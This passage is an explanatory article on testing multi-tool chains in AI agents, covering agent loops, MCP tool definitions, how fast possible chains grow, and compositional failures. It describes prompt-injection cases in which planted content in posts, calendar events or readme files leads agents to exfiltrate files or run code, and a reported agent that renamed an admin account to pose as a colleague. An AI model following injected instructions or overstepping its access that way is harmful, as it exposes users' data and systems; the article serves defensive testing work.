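# Testing Multi-Tool Chains in AI Agents: How Many Sequences There Are and Which to Test

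## What is a tool chain, and how does an agent come to run one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description, and defined inputs and outputs. Tools can search files, send email or run code, for example. Many tasks take several calls. A *tool chain* is an ordered sequence of two or more tool calls in one agent session, and its length is the number of calls.

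Developers can test each tool alone, like any other function. Such tests miss *compositional failures*, in which a combination of calls goes wrong or does harm even though each call is correct and permitted on its own. To look for these failures, a tester has to choose which chains to test, and choosing requires some idea of how agents produce them.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without requesting another call. Anthropic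 documents the same cycle for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes Copilot's version, in which the model receives the full history at every step, including all earlier calls and their results.

The model writes out the name of a tool and its arguments in a structured format, and the surrounding system parses that output and makes the call (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*). This helps testers because every call passes through ordinary code that can log it, block it or return a fake result.

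Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it answers a single message. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, both Codex and Anthropic's kit replace older messages with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. So a long chain can fail in ways that its shorter pieces would not if run separately.

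Most of what a model knows about a tool comes from the tool's definition. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), is a common standard for connecting tools to AI applications. Under its current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Tools*), a definition includes a unique name, a plain-language description and an input schema. A *schema* is a machine-readable list of fields that gives each field's type and marks which fields are required. The specification's example weather tool has one required field, a string with a city name or zip code. An output schema is optional. Without one, a tool may return plain text, and the model has to find the value for the next call in that text.

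### An office assistant with twelve tools

Take an invented office assistant with the following tools.

| Tool | What a call takes | What comes back or changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| web_search | a query | titles and addresses of web pages |
| fetch_page | a web address | the text of the page |
| read_email | a search term | messages from the user's inbox |
| search_files | a query | paths and dates of matching files |
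| read_file | a path | the text of the file |
| query_database | a query | matching records |
| write_file | a path and some text | a new or overwritten file |
| delete_file | a path | one file fewer |
| send_email | recipient, subject, body | an email goes out |
| post_message | a channel and some text | a message in the team chat |
| http_request | an address and some data | a reply from the other server, which now has the data |
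| run_code | code, or the path of a script | the program's output, and whatever else the program does |

The first six only read, provided that query_database has read-only access. The other six can change something or send something out.

Now suppose that a user types: "Find the notes from Tuesday's budget meeting and email a short summary to Dana." The request includes Dana's address. An ordinary run goes like this:

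1. The model requests search_files with the query "budget meeting notes". The program runs the search and returns two files, each with a path and a date.
2. The model picks the file with Tuesday's date and requests read_file with its path. Four pages of notes come back.
3. The model writes a summary and requests send_email, with Dana's address as the recipient and the summary as the body. A confirmation comes back.
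4. The model produces a message to the user, "I sent Dana the summary", and no further call, so the loop ends.

This is a chain of length three. A *transition* is one tool call followed directly by another, and this chain has two: search_files to read_file, and read_file to send_email.

The record of such a run is a *trace*. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as a sequence of calls τ = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ) followed by the final response, where each call cᵢ pairs a tool's name with its arguments. Here k is 3. For testing chains, it helps to include the result of every call as well, because without the results nobody can check where an argument came from.

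### How one call feeds another

In the budget example, search_files returns the file path that read_file takes as its argument. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding security flaws in chains, calls this a direct dependency, meaning that a later tool takes a field from an earlier tool's output as its argument, possibly after the model has lightly reworked it. The step from read_file to send_email is also direct, although the model reworks the output more heavily, condensing four pages of notes into a paragraph.

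A recent change to MCP makes more of these links visible. The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to preserve state between calls. A shopping cart server now returns an identifier from one tool, create_basket, and expects it as an argument to another, add_item. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the release, recommended this over hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. The identifier is also visible to the tester. However, the model must now carry the right identifier forward, and with two open baskets it could pick the wrong one.

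An indirect dependency runs through a *carrier*, which is a file, database record or other store where one tool leaves something that a later tool uses. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that downloads content, writes it to a file and then runs the file. For the office assistant, that chain would be fetch_page, write_file, run_code. The run_code tool needs only a path as its argument, and it reads the text from the web off the disk.

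Indirect links are harder to spot in a trace. Between write_file and run_code, the assistant might read three emails and post a message to the team chat, all unrelated to the file. A tester who looks only at transitions between consecutive calls would miss the connection between the two. Files also outlast the session, so a file downloaded on Monday is still there on Thursday.

A tool's result can also affect which tool the agent calls next, even if no value from the result is passed as an argument. If search_files finds nothing, the model may try read_email in case somebody emailed the notes. This makes agents vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. An attacker can plant these instructions in any *untrusted input*, meaning content that an outsider can write and a tool brings into the agent's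 context, such as a web page or an incoming email. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the user asks only for the latest social media posts on a conference. One post contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, reading a local configuration file and emailing its contents to the attacker.

### Who sets the order of the calls

In ordinary software, the programmer usually decides the order of the steps. A script that mails out meeting notes finds the file, opens it and sends it, in that order, every time. If the script has branches, each one is in the source code, where a tester can read it and write a test for it. Users can still click a program's buttons in any order, but software testers have dealt with that problem for a long time.

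An agent's developer supplies the tools and instructions, and the model picks each call during the run, based on everything the earlier calls returned. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled" for this reason. Abuzakuk and colleagues consider this the main attraction of agents, because one system can handle a wide variety of tasks without a developer programming the control flow for each. But since nobody writes the sequence in advance, testers can't find the possible chains by reading source code.

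The same request can produce different chains on different runs. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office-like tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting, and ran every task ten times on each model, for 1,140 traces in all. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Ten runs of one task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences of tool names on average, depending on the model.

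The sequences still tended to resemble one another. Yagubyan measured the similarity of two sequences as 1 minus their edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other) divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose that on a second run of the budget request the model opens both files before writing to Dana. The chain then has four calls, one insertion separates it from the original, and the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The mean across the experiment was 0.87. Arguments varied more, with a mean overlap of 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two calls 60% of the time. Vague requests ("Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow") gave less consistent chains than precise ones.

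Greater variation was also associated with more failures. When a model's sequences for a task were most alike, it completed the task correctly in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when they were least alike. Task difficulty may explain some of this gap, since hard tasks could cause both varied sequences and mistakes. Differences in arguments showed no significant relation to correctness, but I think testers should still examine arguments, because the tasks were benign and a direct dependency puts one tool's output into another tool's argument.

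The models in that experiment, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are old now, but newer ones vary too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released up to mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general research and one for customer service. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, which the paper calls "what but not when". The agents therefore scored higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in their sequences. Part of that gap is expected, because a change of order lowers only the sequence score, while a change in the mix lowers both. Still, the agents did not follow a fixed order of calls even with the randomness turned down.

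Permissions can also change which chain an agent runs. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and many agents have rules that block certain calls automatically. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. If a rule stops the office assistant from using send_email, it might send Dana the summary with post_message instead, creating a chain that the tester may not have listed.

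### Tools from other people's servers

The set of tools is not fixed either. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to AI applications through the protocol. When a user connects one, the application retrieves the server's list of tools and adds them to those the model can choose from. Bolin shows a tool list for Codex that includes both a weather tool from an MCP server and the built-in tool for running shell commands. The Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the shell tool, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

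Suppose someone connects a calendar server with two tools, list_events and create_event, to the office assistant. The assistant can now read an email, create an event from it and announce the event in the team chat. No developer wrote that chain: the calendar server's developers may not know about post_message, and the assistant's developers tested the assistant before create_event was added. Zhao and colleagues counted 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers in a survey of public MCP platforms, so no server's developer can test against every possible addition.

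The list of tools can also change when no one has connected a new server. A server may add or remove tools while it is in use and notify the application, and it may offer different tools to users with different permissions. So two employees with the same assistant can have different sets of possible chains, and a test suite that was complete one week can have gaps the next.

### A budget of a few thousand tests

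Even with a fixed tool list, nobody can test every chain, because twelve tools allow 248,832 different chains of exactly five calls, before any choice of arguments. Each test also requires a request that leads the agent to run the chosen chain, an environment with suitable files and emails, and usually several runs, because the agent may run a different chain.

Wu and colleagues used an automated system to analyse 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. They extracted 2,388 *candidate chains*, or about 120 per application. Candidate chains are those that analysis marks, before any test has run, as feasible and worth testing. Going by this study, a tester can run a few hundred chain tests, or perhaps a few thousand, and so has to choose which chains to test.

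## How fast does the number of possible chains grow?

The office assistant can call any of its 12 tools at each step, so it has 12 × 12 = 144 possible chains of length two. Each further call multiplies the count by 12, so there are 1,728 possible chains of length three and about 3.26 million of lengths two to six combined. In general, n tools allow nᵏ chains of length k. These counts include only sequences of tool names and ignore the arguments for now.

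### Repeats and order

The formula nᵏ includes chains that use a tool more than once, and agents do repeat tools. Tasks in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark built on 86 MCP servers, take 6 steps on average but use only 3 distinct tools. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), an agent finding out who overspent a travel budget calls the same expense lookup 20 times, once for each team member. Repeats can also be the fault a tester is looking for. If the assistant calls send_email twice with the same arguments, Dana gets the summary twice.

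If no tool may appear twice, the assistant has 12 choices for the first call, 11 for the second and 10 for the third, which makes 1,320 chains of length three. For n tools and chains of length k, the count is n(n−1)…(n−k+1). This count suits a tester who only wants to know whether the order of different tools matters, for example whether anything breaks when delete_file comes before read_file instead of after it. These tests would miss the duplicate email because they never call the same tool twice.

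Any k different tools can appear in k! = k × (k−1) × … × 1 orders, so ignoring order as well divides the count by k!. That leaves n(n−1)…(n−k+1)/k! unordered sets, or 220 sets of three for the assistant. Permission reviewers need this count because they decide whether an agent should hold certain tools together, such as read_email and http_request.

Unordered sets can also be the right count when a model requests several calls in one message. In the traces of *IdeaTrail* (2026), which records agents developing research ideas, the median is three calls per message, and the results come back only after the whole batch. None of the three calls can use another's output, so their order usually makes no difference. It still can if the calls share a carrier, as when one message asks for both write_file and read_file on the same path. (If a batch may contain the same tool more than once, there are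 364 possible batches of three instead of 220.)

| Length | 12 tools, with repeats | 12 tools, no repeats | 12 tools, unordered sets | 50 tools, with repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 144 | 132 | 66 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1,320 | 220 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 11,880 | 495 | 6.25 million |
| 5 | 248,832 | 95,040 | 792 | 312.5 million |
| 6 | 2,985,984 | 665,280 | 924 | 15.6 billion |
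| 2 to 6 | 3,257,424 | 773,652 | 2,497 | 15.9 billion |

For most chain testing, the count with repeats is the right one, and all the figures below use it. Fifty tools is realistic. The 20 applications that Wu and colleagues analysed had 49.9 tools on average, and Anthropic describes a setup with five MCP servers and 58 tools.

### More tools and longer chains

The count nᵏ grows polynomially with the number of tools, n, and exponentially with the chain length, k. Doubling the tools multiplies the pairs by 4, the triples by 8 and the chains of length k by 2ᵏ, so if the assistant's 12 tools become 24, its 1,728 triples become 13,824. Each additional call multiplies the count by n, so if the assistant keeps its 12 tools and its chains grow from three calls to six, the count rises from 1,728 to almost 3 million.

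This also means that the longest chains make up most of any total. Of the assistant's possible chains of two to six calls, 92% have exactly six, so a tester who stops at five calls excludes most of the chains.

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, found that most offered four tools or fewer, while the largest offered 256. When the survey came out, OpenAI limited developers to 128 tools, which allow 16,384 pairs and about 2.1 million triples. It recommended fewer than 20 to improve accuracy in choosing tools. A shorter list also leaves fewer chains to test, since 20 tools allow only 400 pairs and 8,000 triples.

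Newer agents can get around such limits by searching a catalog of tools. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* lets a model work with hundreds or thousands of tools while loading only the three to five it needs. The number of possible chains still depends on the whole catalog, because the model can search again after any call and load different tools. A catalog of 1,000 tools allows a million pairs and a billion triples.

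Real chains are also much longer than six calls. Agents in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) made 151,569 calls over 7,040 tasks, or about 21.5 per task. *WorkBorne* (2026), which sets tasks in workspaces of several hundred files, reports an average of 57.5 calls per task. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) mentions research problems that can take 600 search calls. Twelve tools allow about 4.6 × 10²² chains of 21 calls, so testing every chain of that length is infeasible.

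People who test graphical interfaces ran into the same growth years ago with sequences of clicks and keystrokes. *Using GUI Run-Time State as Feedback to Generate Test Cases* describes algorithms that test every two-way interaction between events, but says that doing the same for longer interactions is impossible. The two-way tests had found many faults, and tests of certain longer combinations had found more. Testing all 144 of the assistant's pairs is similarly feasible, but there's no reason to expect it to find every fault.

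### The cost of one more tool

When a developer adds a thirteenth tool, the new pairs are those that contain it. It can come before any of the 12 old tools, after any of them, or before itself, which gives 12 + 12 + 1 = 25. For n existing tools:

(n+1)² − n² = 2n + 1

The same reasoning works for triples. The new tool can take one of the three positions while old tools fill the other two (3n² chains), it can take two positions (3n chains), or it can take all three:

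(n+1)³ − n³ = 3n² + 3n + 1

Adding a thirteenth tool creates 432 + 36 + 1 = 469 new triples. The number of new chains rises with the number of tools already there, so a fifty-first tool adds 101 pairs and 7,651 triples, even if it is no more complicated than the thirteenth.

People usually add tools one server at a time, though. The two-tool calendar server takes the assistant from 12 tools to 14, which adds 52 pairs and 1,016 triples. GitHub's server had 91 tools when Microsoft surveyed it, and connecting all of them would take the 12-tool assistant from 1,728 triples to about 1.09 million. GitHub also offers subsets of its tools at separate addresses, and with a subset of 35 the assistant would have 103,823 triples. That is still far too many to test, but leaving out unneeded tools removes about nine tenths of the triples.

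### Arguments, starting states and repeated runs

Testing a sequence of tools once reveals little about what happens with other arguments. If a tester tries three kinds of argument for every call (an ordinary value, an empty one and a very long one), the number of possible chains is the same as with three times as many tools. With 12 tools, each call has 12 × 3 = 36 options, which gives 36² = 1,296 pairs and 36³ = 46,656 triples.

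The starting state matters as well. In *Using a Pilot Study to Derive a GUI Model for Automated Testing*, Xie and Memon describe a crash in a Windows XP administration program. The user tries to connect to another computer, types a very long string as its name and closes the error message that follows. The program then appears to work normally until the user opens a certain Properties window, which crashes it. With a short name it doesn't crash, so the result of opening the window depends on the state left by an argument entered several steps earlier. For the office assistant, relevant states might include whether a file already exists or whether Monday's download is still on the disk.

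The same crash would still happen if the user did almost anything between closing the error message and opening the window. So a test of the few steps that matter can expose a fault that also occurs in a much longer sequence, and a tester doesn't need to run every 21-call chain to find it.

Two more multipliers, the choice of model and the number of repeat runs, are specific to agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a report on regression testing, treats the model as a separate dimension of coverage because the same prompt and tools can behave very differently with another model. Agents also vary from run to run, so a single pass is weak evidence. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario.

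With a argument variants per call, s starting states, m models and r runs of each test, the total is

(a × n)ᵏ × s × m × r

With three argument variants per call, two starting states, two models and only five runs, the 144 pairs become 25,920 test runs, and the 1,728 triples become 933,120. Only the factor for argument variants grows with chain length. The other factors together multiply the total by 20 at any length, which is less than the increase from adding two more calls.

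### What testing everything would cost

Wu and colleagues used 120.8 million tokens on 2,388 candidate chains, or about 50,600 tokens each. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit for billing.) The average candidate also took about 100 tool calls and 100 seconds on a single machine. These averages include the whole process of finding the chains, getting the agent to run them reliably, and attacking them. Applied to the office assistant, they give the following rough extrapolation:

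| Chains to test | Number | Tokens | Time on one machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 144 | 7.3 million | 4 hours |
| All triples | 1,728 | 87 million | 2 days |
| All chains of four | 20,736 | 1.05 billion | 25 days |
| All chains of two to six | 3,257,424 | 165 billion | 10.6 years |

These figures could be off by a factor of several. Wu and colleagues tested only for security flaws, on chains that had already passed a plausibility check. A senseless chain might cost less to test, because the tester gives up on it early, or more, because it takes many attempts to find a request that makes the agent run it. Cost also depends on length. The 200 chains they checked by hand averaged 3.7 links, so a chain of two calls should cost less than the average and one of six calls probably more.

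Dollar costs are even less certain. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, but the 7,605 trials in the same report cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. Running each of the 3.26 million chains once would cost about $97,000 at 3 cents a run, and between $16 million and $49 million at $5 to $15 a run.

Cheaper models would only slightly increase the length of chains that a given budget can cover. To test all chains one call longer for the same money, the price of a test would have to fall to a twelfth with 12 tools, or to a fiftieth with 50.

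### Ruling chains out

Most of these sequences are not worth testing. It is hard to think of a task for which the assistant would post a message, delete a file, search the web and then delete another file. Wu and colleagues give the example of a tool that summarises a document followed by one that creates a database index. The first tool's output fits the second's input, since both are text, but no sensible task would connect them. So nᵏ is an upper bound on the number of sequences of tool names, and it is more useful to know how many of them a tester can rule out.

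A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that after any call only b of the n tools make sense as the next one. The first call can still be any tool, so the number of chains of length k is

n × bᵏ⁻¹

If b is 3, the number of chains of two to six calls the assistant can make falls from 3.26 million to 4,356, which is not far beyond a budget of a few thousand tests. If b is 4, the number is 16,368, so the count is very sensitive to b. The growth is still exponential, but with a smaller base. Even with b at 3, there are about 42 billion chains of 21 calls.

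Testers can cut the count in several ways. *Who Tests the Testers?*, a 2026 paper on auditing agent safety tests, has a language model list valid workflows that a real user might trigger, then consider how each could go wrong. The paper argues that this explores the possibilities more efficiently than writing test cases directly. Wu and colleagues instead traced which tools can pass data to a dangerous operation. This left about 120 candidate chains per application, whereas 50 tools allow 125,000 triples alone. However, their figure leaves out every chain that doesn't end in one of the dangerous operations on their list, so it isn't an estimate of how many sensible chains exist.

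Past usage can help too, but treating a chain as impossible just because nobody has seen it yet is risky. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) indexed the call sequences in a set of benchmark runs, and some of those sequences had only one observed next tool. But in runs kept out of the index, 2.3% to 43.4% of steps, depending on the environment, came after a sequence that the index did not contain.

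Judging chains by whether they make sense also has a weakness, because an attacker's chain doesn't need to make sense for the user's task. A filter that keeps only sensible workflows might well throw out the chain in Zhao and colleagues' example, where a request for conference posts ended with a configuration file in the attacker's inbox.

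## What can go wrong in a chain when each tool works as intended?

Each of the office assistant's twelve tools could pass all of its own tests, and the assistant could still leak a customer's record or delete the only copy of a contract. Some of these compositional failures happen when an attacker's text reaches a tool that can do damage. Others happen without an attacker, because calls run in a harmful order, the next step relies on a wrong reading of one tool's output, or small mistakes add up over a long chain.

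### Untrusted content reaching a sink

A *sink* is a tool operation with serious effects, such as running code or sending data out. Suppose the user asks the assistant to deal with this morning's email, and a message from a stranger contains a script and a request to run it. The assistant calls read_email and then run_code, which is a sink. read_email returns the message accurately and run_code runs the code it receives, so neither tool has a bug to fix. The harm comes from passing a stranger's script to run_code.

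*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the security company LayerX, describes a test of Anthropic's desktop application with two connectors. One reads Google Calendar, and the other, Desktop Commander, can run programs on the user's computer. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download some code and run it, and Claude followed them. LayerX objects that nothing stops Claude from passing data from a low-risk connector to a high-risk one. It doesn't claim that either connector malfunctioned.

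Anthropic declined to change anything. Infosecurity Magazine's February 2026 report, *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, quotes the company's reply that the problem "falls outside our current threat model", since users choose which servers to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. LayerX also says that no confirmation prompt appeared, but it disagrees with Anthropic about who should prevent the attack. The maximum severity score of 10 is LayerX's own rating. Under Anthropic's position, whoever installs a combination of tools is responsible for checking it.

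The case also shows why a simple rule against following instructions in a calendar would not work well. People put their own reminders in their calendars, and "run the monthly report" might be what the user wants done. The calendar tool returns the user's own notes and a stranger's invitation in the same form.

Another case involved two of Anthropic's reference MCP servers, Filesystem, which reads and writes files, and a server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that an outsider could run code on the user's machine if the agent had both servers and read text the outsider had planted, such as a project's readme file. The Filesystem server could write a script but could not give it permission to run. But Git reads its settings from files, and some settings tell it to run commands. The Filesystem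 server could write those settings, and the Git server would then act on them.

Combining the tools was only part of the problem in this case, because the Git server had faults of its own. A user could restrict it to one repository (a folder whose history Git tracks), but the server never checked later calls against that restriction, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026). Its tool for creating repositories accepted any location on the disk. Tests of the Git server alone could have caught both faults. The maintainers removed the creation tool, according to their advisory, copied in CIRCL's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025). The Filesystem server needed no such repair for its part in the chain, because it is meant to write files.

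Anthropic's handling of the reports suggests that a combination can change how serious a fault looks. Cyata first reported the unchecked locations in June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as informative without accepting it. Cyata sent a second report in July that included the route to running code, and Anthropic accepted it in September. But the second report also contained a new fault in the Git server, so the combination may not have been the only reason Anthropic accepted it.

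Attackers can also spread a harmful goal over several calls that each look harmless. Studies that have shown this include one by Li and colleagues from 2025 and an AAAI conference paper on fragmented intent.

### Private data reaching an outside party

The office assistant can leak data without any attacker. Suppose the user asks it to check a customer's postal address with an outside validation service. The assistant calls query_database, which returns the customer's whole record, and then http_request, which sends that record to the service. The service needed only the street and the postcode, but it now also has the customer's phone number and the notes on an unpaid bill. The assistant had permission both to read the record and to contact the service.

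A tester who checks only whether the address came back as valid would pass this run. To catch the leak, the test has to compare what http_request sent with what the service needed. The chain read_file, post_message raises a similar problem if some team chat channels include clients, because posting a summary there might breach confidence even if the same summary would be fine in an internal channel.

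When an attacker is involved, the private data can come from almost anywhere the agent can read, such as the configuration file in Zhao and colleagues' example. Reading the data and sending it out may require different servers. Cyata notes that the Git server's flaws could bring arbitrary files into the model's context but offered no direct way to send them out. If the agent also had http_request or send_email, an attacker could try to use that tool to send the files.

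### Harm that depends on earlier calls

Suppose the user asks the assistant to archive an old contract. The assistant calls read_file, uses write_file to save a copy in the archive folder, and calls delete_file on the original. Later in the same session, the user asks it to free space by clearing the archive folder. The assistant calls search_files to list the folder and delete_file on everything in it. The contract is now gone, although every call did what the user asked.

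The order matters. If the assistant clears out the archive folder before archiving the contract, the copy survives. A test that only asks the assistant to empty a full archive folder would also pass, because in that test the originals still exist. To find this failure, the tester has to run the archiving and then the cleanup in one test, and check whether any copy of the contract is left.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague a message that was addressed to Alex and contained its question. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting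 for a reply.

The chat software handled both the renaming and the message correctly. The agent should not have renamed the account, but the software allowed it. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A tester who looked only at the long wait would therefore miss the renamed account, which nobody had changed back.

Rerunning the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the name back either. Wang and colleagues reviewed 95 failed runs of systems of cooperating agents and judged that restoring the agents' own state would have fixed only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

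### Mismatches between tools

Two tools can also use different forms or meanings for a value. Suppose the company's database stores revenue in thousands of dollars. The user asks for last month's figure, query_database returns 1250, and the assistant uses send_email to tell Dana that revenue was $1,250 instead of $1.25 million. The query returned the correct number and the email arrived, so both tools worked as intended. A tester who checks only that the output has the right type would miss the mistake, because the type "number" doesn't specify the unit.

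Format mismatches are often easier to notice than mismatches of meaning, which usually produce no error. If a tool requires a date and receives "next Tuesday", it can reject the call with an error, and the model can try again. But if a search for open contracts returns only the first 20 of 35 matching files, the assistant might report that the company has 20 open contracts.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of problem by giving 19 models tasks in 13 made-up API environments. APIs are the interfaces through which programs use online services, and the researchers work at Postman, which makes software for developing them. In some tasks, the service rejected a badly formed request and the model had to repair it. In others, the model had to choose among similar sources, such as a current reading, an outdated version of the same service with different numbers,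 and a summary with rounded numbers.

Excluding tasks that no model passed, models passed 92% of the repair tasks and 80.5% of the tasks with look-alike sources. This fits the idea that silent mismatches are harder to catch, but the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways.

The last handover, from the agent to the user, can also fail. On the longest tasks, 77% of the failed runs had left the services in the correct state and failed only because the final answer had a wrong value, a missing field or the wrong form. Nearly all of these failures, 167 of 169, came from two of the made-up environments, so the 77% is not a general rate for agents. Still, a test that checks only the final state can pass a run that gives the user a wrong answer.

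Wang and colleagues found a related problem in the software around the model. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding program then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The filter was meant to stop certain content and the program to return an answer, but together they gave the user something that only looked like a result.

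### Small errors over many calls

Even with faultless tools, the model sometimes picks the wrong one or fills in a wrong argument. Suppose each call is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one call makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five calls in a chain are right is then

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

If a model has a 98% chance of making each call correctly, and errors are independent, the probability that it makes every call correctly is about 0.67 for 20 calls and 0.36 for 50. So a model that does well on every single-call test could still fail most long tasks.

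Errors in the same run are usually related. Suppose an assistant makes five calls per run, and each call is right 98% of the time. If the assistant misreads 2% of requests and gets every call wrong on those requests only, the whole chain succeeds in 98% of runs. If no run contains more than one error, each call fails in a different 2% of runs, and the chain succeeds in 90%. The success rate must therefore lie between 90% and 98%. Assuming that errors are independent gives about 90.4%, which is almost at the bottom of that range.

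This holds only if each call succeeds 98% of the time inside the chain. A tester who measures each call with a clean history may get a higher rate than the model achieves after several earlier calls. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scores each call twice, once with a correct history and once with the history the model produced, including its errors. The difference between the two scores measures how much early mistakes reduce the success of later calls.

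Other studies suggest that agents perform worse later in a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of these failed runs, the trace contained information that contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs in that study, so the percentages may not be exact.

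Several 2026 benchmarks report success by task length. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) built 750 tasks from 121 MCP servers and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) grouped tasks by duration and scored single attempts. Wan and colleagues joined up to 20 dependent subtasks into one task.

| Benchmark | Models | Success on short tasks | Success on long tasks |
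| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamiński and colleagues | 24 | 39% (1–2 tools) | 13% (5 or more tools) |
| Wan and colleagues | 19 | 93% (1 subtask) | 74% (20 subtasks) |
| *Beyond pass@1* | 10 | 76% ("short") | 51% ("long") |

The levels in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than length. In the benchmark by Kamiński and colleagues, for example, the hardest tasks required choosing among servers as well as combining several steps. The design of Wan and colleagues isolates length better because each long task is built from the same environment and tools as its short ones. Their 74% excludes tasks that no model passed, and including those lowers it to 61%. Subtasks also don't correspond one-to-one with calls, since successful runs of the 20-subtask tasks took a median of 14 calls.

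Counting the calls an agent actually made would not give a cleaner comparison. *ToolMATH* (2026) found that GPT-5 often solved a mathematics problem directly when the alternative was a long series of tool calls, so its traces provide little evidence of how well it would handle long chains if it had to.

Wan and colleagues also tested the assumption that subtasks succeed or fail independently. Multiplying each model's success rates on the separate subtasks predicts that 41% of the 20-subtask runs should succeed, but 74% did. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on. The rest may come from related errors, since a model that handles the early part of an environment well tends to handle the later part well too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that, for two models, multiplying the rates gave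 too low an estimate beyond a few steps.

*Beyond pass@1* reaches the opposite conclusion, that reliability falls faster than independence predicts. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where independence predicts 0.758⁴ ≈ 33%. Averaged over all ten models, though, success on the long tasks was 51%, well above the 0.763⁴ ≈ 34% that the same calculation gives. Individual models differ widely from the average, so the study may show a faster decline for some models but does not establish one in general.

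Related errors alone can't explain the faster decline that the paper attributes to them. If the error rate for each step stays the same, errors that tend to occur in the same runs leave more runs with no errors than unrelated errors would. The success rate can fall below the prediction only if steps in long tasks go wrong more often than steps in short ones, perhaps because earlier mistakes have corrupted the history.

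*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the idea that steps fail independently as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. If failures aren't independent, single-call pass rates can make a chain look safer or riskier than it is, so getting a reliable figure requires running the whole chain.

### Safe apart, unsafe together

Permissions combine in a similar way, and Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The paper describes an agent by its set of capabilities and a list of rules about what those capabilities make possible. Each rule is a *hyperedge*, an arrow that can start from several capabilities at once and applies only when all of them are present. In an ordinary graph, every arrow starts from a single point, so an arrow from u to v means that having u is enough to get v.

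The *closure* of an agent's capabilities is everything the agent can reach from them. A tester can compute it by starting with those capabilities, applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The proof needs only two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, one forbidden outcome, f, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. For the office assistant, u₁ could be reading private files, u₂ could be sending data to an outside server, and f could be the presence of private data on that server.

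| Starting set | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {u₁} | No, u₂ is missing | {u₁} | Yes |
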